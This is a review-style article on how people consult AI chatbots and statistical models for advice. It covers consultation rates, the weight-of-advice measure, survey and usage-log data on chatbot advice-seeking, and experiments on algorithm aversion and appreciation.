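# Personal AI assistants as advisers: when people consult them and how much weight their advice gets

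## The two ways an AI adviser affects a decision, and how each is measured

A personal AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that a person consults on their own initiative. It acts as an adviser when the person asks about a decision, such as whether to take a job, what to do about a rash, or how to answer a sister's angry letter. Psychologists and economists studied advisers long before chatbots existed, and most of the tools for measuring a chatbot's influence come from that work.

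Take a woman of sixty whose former employer offers her a lump sum in exchange for her pension. She has to work out what sum would be fair and then decide whether to sign. She may ask a chatbot about it or she may not. If she doesn't ask, the chatbot has no effect on her decision, however good its answer would have been. If she does ask, she may adopt its figure, ignore it, or settle somewhere between its figure and her own. Economists call the question of whether she asks at all the extensive margin, and the question of how far the answer moves her once she has it the intensive margin. (Labour economists use the same pair of terms for whether people work and how many hours they put in.)

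Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, apply the two terms to chatbots. The person in their model already has a recommendation from another adviser, such as an employer's software, and consults the assistant with probability p, the consultation rate. They measure the intensive margin by relative trust, the assistant's weight divided by the combined weight of the other adviser and the person's own prior view.

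The consultation rate is the share of occasions on which people could ask an assistant for advice and do. It is hard to observe because a chatbot company's logs don't record the occasions when someone could have asked but didn't. Experimenters solve this by creating the occasions themselves, but they still have to decide what counts as a consultation. Liu and Sinchaisri record attempts separately from successful consultations, since a person who tries to reach the assistant and fails still decides without its advice.

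### Weight of advice

For the intensive margin there is a standard instrument, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the "judge") estimates some quantity, receives an adviser's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final estimate. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe a typical case. Undergraduates dated fifteen historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls, saw someone else's estimate for each, and could revise their own, with a bonus of one shekel for every answer of better than average accuracy. The usual measure of what the advice did is:

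weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman with the pension offer first thinks 100,000 would be fair, the chatbot suggests 140,000, and she settles on 120,000. She has moved 20,000 of the 40,000 between her first figure and the chatbot's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. Researchers often change these values to 0 and 1 respectively.

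The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. Had the chatbot's figure been 101, a final estimate of 103 would give a weight of 3 and a final estimate of 98 a weight of −2, though she barely changed her estimate in either case. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore dropped rounds in which the gap was under five units, in a task where forecasts could run to 1,000, and limited the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1. Other cut-offs barely changed their results, but the method of averaging made a large difference. For advice labelled as coming from an employer's AI system, the average of individual weights was 0.38, while a single weight fitted to all of the same people's forecasts at once was 0.65, because the fit gives most influence to the rounds with the widest gaps. Anyone comparing weights across studies therefore has to check which method each study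 used.

Advice that only confirms her estimate is a worse problem. If her own figure was 140 and the chatbot's is also 140, the weight-of-advice formula divides by zero and gives no result. Løhre and Halkjelsvik, who studied advice on a Norwegian television game show, had to discard three of their 147 cases for this reason. Yet the confirmation may be why she signs that afternoon instead of phoning a pensions adviser. Weight of advice misses this influence entirely, but confidence ratings taken before and after the advice can detect some of it.

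Some decisions have no numerical scale. A person can estimate a fair sum to the nearest thousand, but must then either sign the agreement or not. For such choices, experimenters count how often people switch after getting advice. Someone who goes from near certainty to real doubt still counts as unmoved if she keeps her original choice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 and found that people resist advice less in choice tasks than in estimation tasks. The weight people give advice in an estimation task is therefore a poor guide to how often they will follow a recommendation to sign.

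The design is also limited because it makes the judge commit to a number before any advice arrives. In several experiments that Kämmer and colleagues review, participants who had not first made their own estimate gave final estimates closer to the adviser's. Someone who asks a chatbot "what would be a fair offer?" may have no figure in mind, so the weight measured in the laboratory probably understates how much the advice influences her.

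### Egocentric discounting

In estimation tasks, people usually move only part of the way to the advice. Kämmer and colleagues put the typical shift at about one third of the distance, and a meta-analysis cited by Løhre and Halkjelsvik found an average weight of 0.39. People give their own opinion more weight than somebody else's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. But few people move 39% of the way on each question. Weights tend to cluster at 0, around 0.5 and at 1, which suggests that people mostly choose one of the two estimates or settle about halfway between them.

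Researchers treat discounting advice as a mistake because averaging two estimates can cancel their errors. Say the fair sum is 120. The woman's 100 is 20 too low, the chatbot's 140 is 20 too high, and the average is exactly right. When a person and an adviser are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 will usually beat any smaller weight. But errors cancel only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the fair sum is 150, both are too low, and the average misses by 30, halfway between her miss of 50 and the chatbot's miss of 10. Averaging then only protects her from relying on the worse estimate. On the Norwegian game show, contestants and their advisers landed on opposite sides of the truth only 30 times in 147. Averaging the two estimates every time would have given contestants an average error of 21% of the response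 scale, compared with 22% if they had ignored the advice.

The benchmark of 0.5 also assumes that the adviser is as good as the judge, so a low weight is an error only if the advice was good enough to deserve more. When the advice is the average of four independent people, each as good as the judge, weighting all five opinions equally gives the advice a weight of 0.8. The woman should give well over half the weight to a chatbot that handles annuity arithmetic far better than she does, but none if it has misread the rules of her pension scheme.

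### Advice people ask for and advice they are given

Most of these experiments showed participants advice on a screen that they had not asked for. Of the articles that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 68.5% dealt with how people use advice and only 29.4% with what leads people to seek or give it. Chatbot users do ask for advice, so if asking makes people more receptive, experiments that impose it will underestimate how much weight people give advice in ordinary life.

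Research on human advisers gives some support to this. A study of nearly 900 workers, summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, found that people put far more trust in advice they had requested. They believed that advisers they had asked wanted to help, but suspected those who volunteered an opinion of serving their own interests, and friendship did not reduce this suspicion. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, which combines a survey of recent conversations with a hypothetical scenario, reports that recipients rated unsolicited advice as less useful and were less likely to act on it. These findings are based mostly on people's own accounts of what they thought and would do. The suspicion about motives also concerns colleagues, and may not carry over to software that answers when someone types a question.

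The game show *Alle mot 1* ("All against one") offers a behavioural test of how much weight people give advice. In each episode, a single contestant estimates quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and tries to beat the viewers' average guess for up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). The contestant may ask for advice three times per episode, once from family or friends, once from celebrities in the studio, and once as the average guess from the contestant's hometown. Across 49 contestants, Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that contestants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.58, with no sign of egocentric discounting.

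The data don't support the natural explanation that contestants gave advice more weight because they could choose when to get it. Most saved advice for the end, when they had to use it or forfeit it, and the mean weight in the last two rounds was 0.59. In the first five rounds, when they could still wait for a question that stumped them, it was 0.54. The comparison is imperfect, because even a contestant using up saved advice wants it more than a student who never asked for it. High stakes, hard questions and an audience may all have raised the weight in every round.

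In the four later seasons of the same data, nobody asked for advice in the first round, when little money was at stake, and about 85% asked in each of the last two rounds. Questions did not get harder as the game went on, so contestants seem to have asked more because more money was at stake. But the amount at stake in the final round had no relation to the weight they gave the advice (the correlation was 0.001). With only 39 final rounds, a modest relation could have gone undetected, but these figures give no evidence that what makes people ask for advice also makes them give it more weight.

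### Why the two averages cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the average consultation rate from one source by the average weight from another gives a valid estimate of a chatbot's total influence only if the people who consult it would, on average, give its advice the same weight as the people who don't.

In a hypothetical group, half the members always consult the assistant and give its advice a weight of 0.6. The other half never consult it, but would give its advice a weight of 0.2 if they did. The assistant's true average influence is 0.30, because it affects only the first half. Multiplying the average consultation rate (0.5) by the average weight (0.4) gives 0.20, which is a third too low. An experiment that shows everyone the advice would give 0.40, which is a third too high, because it includes the reactions of people who would never have consulted the assistant.

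The discrepancy has an exact form:

average influence = average consultation rate × average weight + covariance of the two

In the example the covariance is 0.10. If the pattern were reversed, so that the eager half gave the advice a weight of only 0.2 and the abstainers gave it 0.6, the true influence would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. The product of averages would still be 0.20 and the experimental result would still be 0.40, so neither figure can be used to tell the two cases apart. To do that, researchers would need to measure the average weight among people who actually consult the assistant, counting each person in proportion to how often they consult it.

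People vary widely in how often they consult an assistant. When participants in the experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri had to type in a code to see an assistant's advice, 20 of the 69 never obtained it in ten rounds and three obtained it every time. People also differ in how they use advice: *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021) reports substantial individual differences in the strategies they use for accepting it. It is less clear whether people who ask more often also give advice more weight. The review by Kämmer and colleagues contains evidence that the two rise together and evidence that they move in opposite directions. Difficult tasks make people both more likely to seek advice and more inclined to use it, while confidence in one's own judgement lowers both. When advice is charged for, fewer people ask, but those who have paid give it more weight.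 For a free chatbot, the price effect suggests many casual consultations that carry little weight, and the difficulty effect suggests the opposite. Finding out which effect is stronger would require measuring both how often people consult the chatbot and how much weight they give its advice, in the same people.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Stated trust is what people say about an adviser's reliability or good will, usually on a rating scale, while reliance is what they do with the advice. If stated trust predicted both whether people consult an adviser and how much weight they give its advice, a survey could replace the experiments at far lower cost.

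There are reasons to doubt that it does. In one experiment that Kämmer and colleagues describe, participants said they would choose advisers mainly for competence, but then went more often to advisers who had expressed warm feelings towards them. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a selective survey of experimental economics since 2020, describes cases where reliance had little to do with confidence in the adviser. In two experiments with real donations at stake, participants handed moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently to shed responsibility. People also underused both human and AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were, which looks more like reluctance to give up control than distrust of machines.

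Irlenbusch uses "trust in AI" to mean the behaviour of relying on AI under uncertainty and with limited control. Experimenters rarely observe trust directly, so they record whether people accept a recommendation, delegate a decision, pay for a service or disclose their data, but people can do each of these for reasons other than trust. The survey covers hiring software, lending tools and robo-advisers as well as chatbots, so many of its findings apply to personal assistants only by analogy.

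Calibrated reliance means relying on advice when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Irlenbusch insists that researchers cannot infer it from use alone. Suppose two people both give a chatbot an average weight of 0.5 over ten questions, five of which it gets wrong. One adopts all the correct answers and ignores the wrong ones; the other does the reverse. A researcher can tell them apart only by knowing which answers were correct. Similarly, algorithm aversion (avoiding or discounting algorithmic advice that would improve the decision, or that one would accept from a human) and algorithm appreciation (giving advice more weight because of its algorithmic label) describe the direction of a response, but showing that the response did harm requires evidence about accuracy. Automation bias, by contrast, involves error by definition, since it includes following an automated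 aid's wrong advice.

Calibration applies to asking for advice as well as to following it. Irlenbusch cites experiments in which people had to decide when to hand a task to an AI, and did it poorly because they could not tell which tasks were hard for them. The woman with the pension offer has the same problem, because she will probably ask about a clause that puzzles her but is less likely to ask about one she has misunderstood.

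## Who asks an AI assistant, and about which decisions

About half of American adults never use an AI chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Asked whether they ever use "AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", 49% said they do, and 24% said they use one every day. In 2024, 33% said they had ever used a chatbot. That earlier question also counted people who had tried one once and given up, so the real increase in use may be larger.

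Not everyone who uses a chatbot asks it for advice. Of all adults, 42% said they use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice, and 10% for emotional support or advice. None of the nine uses in the published results concerns money, legal trouble or changing jobs. Some decisions about these matters must fall under "searching for information", but so must many questions that don't involve a decision.

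The share of people who say they consult a chatbot about their health depends heavily on how the question is worded. PBS reported that a poll by KFF, a health policy research group, found about three in ten adults had sought health information from AI tools in the past year. In Pew's survey, run the same month, only 20% said they get "medical advice" from chatbots, so growth in use can't explain the difference. Many people who look up a lab result probably don't think of it as taking medical advice.

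The highest figure comes from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). The survey listed eight reasons for using a chatbot for health, and 34% of adults said yes to at least one. The most common reason was speed (28%), followed by working out the cause of symptoms (25%). Low cost, learning about treatments and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis each drew 22%. Help with lab results drew 20%, and 18% wanted information they were uncomfortable talking about.

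According to the detailed responses from Pew Research Center (2026), 15% of adults, or 29% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor. This was the least common reason on the list and the only one that named a decision. The figures don't show how often people consult chatbots about this decision, because someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does so every time they feel ill.

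Some people also get AI answers without consulting a chatbot. Among adults aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots but 38% read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

### What the usage records count

Chatbot companies have records of what people type, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studies consumer use of ChatGPT up to July 2025. The team of OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming used a language model to sort each message into Asking, Doing or Expressing, and did not read the messages.

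*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reprints the instructions for sorting messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing. Asking covers messages from people who want facts or guidance so that they can "be better informed or make better decisions". Doing covers requests for a piece of work, such as a more formal version of an email, and Expressing covers messages that are neither. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing.

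The 49% classed as Asking includes messages from anyone who wants to be better informed, so a question about the height of a mountain counts as much as one about a pension. OpenAI nevertheless took the figure as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The category also misses some requests for advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that Expressing was concentrated in areas such as emotional venting and personal relationships. A man who describes a quarrel with his wife may well want to know what to do, even if his message is classed as Expressing.

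The labels are also uncertain. Thoughtful Technologist points out in a critique that the 2025 study checked its classifiers against only 149 conversations. Human labellers agreed only moderately on the conversations' topics, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, used a much narrower definition. The study began with a million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier then selected those in which people asked what they should do in their own personal lives, such as "Should I…?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 qualified, or roughly 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude's users are not typical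 of the population, so the mix of topics may differ among other people.

The gap between 49% and 6% comes mostly from different definitions, though one company also counted messages while the other counted conversations. Even at 6%, a large share of users could ask for guidance at some point. If every conversation had an independent 6% chance of being a request for personal guidance, 71% of people would have made at least one such request after twenty conversations. The true share would be lower because users differ from one another, but this accumulation over many conversations is why surveys that ask whether people have ever sought guidance give much higher numbers than usage records do.

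Neither kind of record shows the share of decisions on which people consult an assistant. Suppose the woman with the pension offer faces four decisions this month and asks a chatbot only about the pension. She sends sixty messages about it and forty about recipes, so 60% of her messages seek advice on a decision, but her consultation rate is one in four. The next month is the same, except that she also sends 200 messages asking the chatbot to draft letters for a charity. The share of her messages that seek advice falls to 20%, while her consultation rate stays at one in four.

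OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), an update from August, reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. Asking is still the largest category outside work. A growing share of Doing would not mean that people had stopped seeking advice, since they may have found more tasks to hand over.

### Money and second opinions

Anthropic's figures put personal finance at 11% of 6%, or about one Claude conversation in 150. Yet MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) states that more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked AI for financial advice, probably more than consult a human adviser. The press release doesn't name a survey for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 49% of US adults used any chatbot three months earlier. In the university's own study, about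 half of 1,000 participants had recently used AI for financial advice or information, but participants in a study about writing prompts may know chatbots better than most people. The true share for American adults is probably below half.

*AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports an HSBC poll in which 57% of affluent US investors said they use AI for financial tasks. Among those users, 51% rely on it for research and analysis, and nearly a quarter, or roughly one in seven of all the investors polled, use it as a second opinion before making a decision. The article doesn't specify whose opinion came first, so some of them may be checking their own idea rather than a professional's. HSBC sells wealth management, so it has an interest in showing that clients still want human advisers.

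Only 7% of the investors said AI was the most influential factor in their latest investment decision, while 59% named financial professionals or institutions as the source of their latest investment idea. These percentages come from different questions and can't be compared directly, since an investor might get an idea from a broker and drop it after asking a chatbot. Of the investors with at least $2 million, who were among the heaviest users of AI, 67% credited professionals with their latest idea and 16% credited AI. Both of these figures come from the same question, and they suggest that wealthy investors use AI alongside their advisers.

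Many people also use chatbots for health in addition to seeing a doctor. More adults use them to learn about a doctor's diagnosis (22%), usually after hearing from the doctor, than to decide whether to see one (15%). In an October survey, 85% of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes and 22% got it from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Those shares total 107%, so at least 7% of adults, or about a third of the chatbot group, must use both.

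In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also consulted family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true figure is probably higher, since some people may have consulted others without mentioning it.

### Who asks and who doesn't

Chatbot use differs more by age than by almost anything else Pew measured. What users ask about differs much less by age, at least for health. The table uses figures from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Dividing the share of adults who ask by the share who use chatbots gives approximate rates among users.

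| Age | Use chatbots | Get medical advice from them | Medical advice, as a share of users | Get emotional support or advice | Emotional support, as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 27% | 41% | 20% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 25% | 41% | 13% | 21% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 17% | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 65+ | 23% | 11% | 48% | 2% | 9% |

Older people who use chatbots are at least as likely as younger users to ask them for medical advice. If more older people started using chatbots, requests for medical advice might rise too, although the older people who use them now may be unusually keen. But even among chatbot users, older people are less likely than younger people to seek emotional support.

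Among adults who never use chatbots, 55% said one reason was that they didn't know how. Inexperience may also lead to worse advice for people who do ask. The MIT Sloan researchers gave two chatbots prompts written by their participants and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers. Prompts from people who had never asked AI about money led to nearly 6% less wealth than prompts from those who had.

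Low cost is a common reason for consulting an AI, but people with the least money, who have the most to gain from a free adviser, consult it least. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and 22% of US adults use chatbots for health partly because it costs little or nothing. Yet 28% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. Use is also lower among people with no more than a high-school education (23%) than among college graduates (44%). Age, education and familiarity with computers may account for much of the income gap, but the published figures don't separate their effects from that of income.

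### Whether distrust keeps people away

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked non-users about five possible reasons. The most common was lack of interest, which 60% called a major reason and 23% a minor one. Concern about personal information was a major reason for 54%, and doubt about accuracy for 45%. Including those who called them minor reasons, the figures rise to 79% and 76%. Only 14% worried that other people would judge them. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start using a chatbot in the next year.

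But many users share these worries. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Non-users made up only 51% of adults, so even if all of them expected this, at least 20% of adults were chatbot users who did too. That is at least two in five users. Among people who use chatbots for health, 26% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

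Some groups with more negative views of AI use chatbots as much as other groups, or more. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most pessimistic about AI. Among them, 48% expect it to harm society and 14% expect it to do good. Women are more negative about AI than men, yet Pew Research Center (2026) found that similar shares of both use chatbots, and women are slightly more likely to seek emotional support or advice from them. Men are more likely to use chatbots every day (27% versus 20%).

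Comparisons between individuals, by contrast, suggest that attitudes do help predict who asks. Of adults who feel more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned than excited. The effect could also run the other way, since people who get useful answers may become more enthusiastic.

Even so, many people who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health. Given the overall rate of 34%, they must make up between 28% and 41% of those who do.

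None of these attitudes is quite the same as stated trust in AI advice. A person can think AI will be bad for society and still believe a chatbot's explanation of a blood test. The question about accuracy comes closest, but only non-users answered it, so we can't tell how much users and non-users differ in their doubts about accuracy.

### What happens after the answer

In a survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who use chatbots for health said the information was extremely or very helpful, and 48% said it was somewhat helpful. Those who found it useless may have stopped asking, which would inflate these percentages. An answer can also be helpful without changing a decision, for instance by explaining a treatment the patient had already agreed to. HSBC's question about the latest investment decision comes closer to measuring influence because it starts from a decision instead of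 from the chatbot, but it relies on investors knowing what influenced them.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked otherwise, and suggests interviewing users after they have received guidance. Both questions matter for measuring influence, because if a chatbot gives the same advice as the friend it replaced, a person may follow it exactly and still make the choice they would have made anyway.

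## Statistical forecasts: refusing the model and giving it weight

Experimenters can find out what people would have done without a machine's advice, because they decide what the alternative is. In some experiments, participants choose between a machine's answer and their own. In others, everyone receives the same answer, but only half are told that a machine produced it. Researchers developed both designs to study how people respond to statistical forecasts, where the "algorithm" is usually a formula that makes a prediction from a few facts about a case, or the average of many people's guesses.

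In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) trace the subject back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human judges did. A later review of 136 studies found that formulas outperformed people by 10% on average. Clinical psychologists greeted Meehl's finding with disbelief, and their reaction became a standard story in the field. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that decades passed before anyone tested whether people distrust algorithms.

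### Betting on the model or on oneself

Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by having people bet. In their first study, 361 participants in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real business students had performed, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

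Three groups first went through 15 practice cases. One saw the model's prediction and the true result for each student, another made their own predictions and saw how they had done, and a third did both. A control group had no practice. Everyone then chose once, for all of the next ten students, whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

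In a larger online version, 1,036 participants instead guessed a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They had ten practice cases, then made one prediction that paid up to a dollar. The counts below come from reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for the admissions task and *Reproducing the original findings* for the airline task.

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model, admissions task | Chose the model, airline task |
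|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster's results | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own results | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's results | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

In the admissions task, 64% of people who hadn't seen the model make predictions chose it, compared with 24% of those who had. In the airline task, the shares were 57% and 43%. Seeing their own mistakes didn't reliably change people's choices. Yet using the model would have earned the average participant more in both tasks, $1.78 instead of $1.38 for the admissions predictions and 49 cents instead of 30 for the airline prediction.

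Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Across their five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model outperform the human. In the two tasks above, even people who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen its results. In a smaller version of the airline task, with 410 participants, that difference was too small to rule out chance.

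The model's lead in the admissions task was hard to see. Judging by the payments, the model came within five percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%, so 15 practice cases would have given the model about three hits and the participant about two. People without practice expected far more hits, 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. Those who had seen both perform estimated 37% and 32%, which was still too optimistic, but their five-point gap was close to the actual four. Although this group rated the model slightly better on average, 77% of them had chosen their own forecasts over the model's. They gave these estimates after choosing, so they may have believed something different at the time.

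In the airline task, the model's error was about half the participants', and seeing it make predictions deterred far fewer people from using it. This fits the idea that people respond to how large the model's advantage looks. But the tasks also differed in pay, who took part and how many predictions the choice covered.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the admissions task, people with no practice gave the model 3.0 and themselves 2.7, while people who had seen both make forecasts rated the two about equally. Across the five studies, participants tended to bet on the forecaster they were more confident in. But most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model at work, so the confidence ratings didn't capture the full effect of watching the model make mistakes.

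Sometimes people's choice depends on their confidence in themselves rather than in the model. In another study, all 206 participants saw both forecasters at work. Fewer of them chose the model when the bonus was easier to earn, with any prediction within 20 percentiles qualifying. This group was about as confident in the model as the other groups were (2.8 against 2.7) but more confident in themselves (3.2 against 2.7).

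But attachment to one's own judgement can't fully explain why people reject the model. When 354 new participants chose between the model and someone else's predictions, seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. Overall, though, they chose it more often than people whose alternative was their own predictions.

### Permission to adjust the forecast

Anyone who chose the model in the admissions task gave up all influence over ten paid predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could keep some influence. They asked 288 participants to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% used them.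 Among those who could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% did. Among those who could replace the model's predictions for only ten of the 20 students, 73% chose the model.

The size of the adjustment people were allowed to make hardly affected whether they accepted the model. In an online study with 816 participants, 47% accepted a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by either ten or five percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by two. Two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, and people allowed that much changed the model's forecasts by only 1.3 on average. In both studies, participants who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions than those who couldn't, because more of them relied on it.

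In the first of these studies, letting people adjust the model's forecasts more than doubled the number who accepted the model. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in stated confidence in the model, so a survey of stated trust would have missed the change.

A fourth group in that study did something closer to consulting a chatbot. They saw the model's prediction for each student before giving their own, and could use it as they liked without committing to follow it. Their predictions were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who predicted without seeing it, so seeing the model's prediction closed more than half of the distance. That shift is larger than the usual one third, perhaps partly because these participants had made no first estimate, although it comes from comparing groups and is not a weight of advice.

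Being able to adjust a model also affected what people thought of it. In a third study, 818 participants made a first round of predictions with the model's help, learned their scores, and chose a method for the second round. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model predicted better than they did, and more likely to choose it again.

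### The same advice under two labels

People discount nearly all advice, so someone who prefers her own forecast to a model's may not distrust models in particular. To separate these two explanations, Logg and colleagues ran judge-advisor experiments in which everyone received the same number and only its label changed. In the first, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed either to "an algorithm" or to the average of earlier participants' estimates, and guessed again. Both labels were true, because averaging many guesses is a very simple algorithm.

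Participants in the next two experiments forecast where songs would place in the US singles chart and how much a fictional person would like a potential date.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from "an algorithm" | Weight of advice from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

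In all three tasks, people gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In the photograph task, their confidence also rose more after advice from an algorithm than after advice from people, by about nine points compared with about four and a half on a scale from 0 to 100. In the attraction experiment, people gave human advice less weight than advice from an algorithm, by a little over 0.1. The 119 researchers who predicted the outcome, recruited mainly through a learned society for the study of judgement, had expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average.

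All of these weights are below 0.5, so algorithm appreciation doesn't mean that people give algorithms enough weight. In another experiment, with 671 participants, some people learned that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. Weighting all the opinions equally would give the person 0.5 and the algorithm almost 1, so people fell further short of equal weighting with the algorithm, even though they relied on it more.

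A repeat of the photograph task offers evidence on whether people who seek out an adviser also give its advice more weight. Some participants were assigned an adviser, and they gave advice from an algorithm a weight of 0.50 and advice from another participant a weight of 0.35. Another 52 could choose between the two advisers, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm. Those 39 gave its advice a weight of 0.52, almost the same as the participants who were assigned the algorithm. Nobody could decline advice, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who would rather not ask.

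The weight people gave the algorithm in the photograph task was almost unrelated to their age (the correlation was −0.05). Surveys, by contrast, find that chatbot use differs greatly by age. The participants' median age was only 28, so there may have been too few older people to reveal a difference.

Professional experience did affect how much weight people gave to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and to 70 people who worked in US national security. One was the photograph task, and the others were about the probability of business and political events, such as Britain starting the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when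 the advice came from the algorithm.

The evidence that this stubbornness made the professionals less accurate is weak because it rests on three events. Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08 on one question, 0.42 on another and 1.55 on the third, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. With different events, the people who ignored the advice might easily have done better. Irlenbusch's survey also suggests that experienced workers may have a reason for caution. In a study by Allen and Choudhury, they resisted algorithmic advice more because they felt more accountable if it was wrong.

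### How both results can be true

The two lines of research used different methods. Dietvorst and colleagues recorded an all-or-nothing choice, usually between the algorithm's forecasts and the participant's own, and often after participants had seen the algorithm make errors. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how much weight participants gave the advice on a continuous scale, gave no feedback on accuracy, and compared the algorithm with other people.

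Suppose the woman with the pension offer again starts at 100,000 and sees a figure of 140,000. With the weights from the photograph task, she would move to 118,000 if the figure came from an algorithm and to 112,000 if it came from other people. This larger move toward the algorithm's figure is algorithm appreciation. If she had to choose between her own figure and the algorithm's, she might well keep her own, because 118,000 is closer to 100,000 than to 140,000. That choice would look like algorithm aversion, even though her opinion of the algorithm had not fallen.

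But an all-or-nothing choice doesn't by itself make people refuse the model, because most people in the control groups chose it. Logg and colleagues repeated the control condition of the airline task with 403 new participants, who knew nothing about the model's record. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% did. The other third kept their own estimate, although the average confidence rating in the group offered that choice was 3.7 for the algorithm and 2.9 for themselves.

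Seeing the model make errors had a larger effect in the admissions task, where it cut support for the model by about 40 percentage points. Being told about errors may be enough to reduce support. In the adjustment experiments, participants only read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and fewer than half accepted it unchanged.

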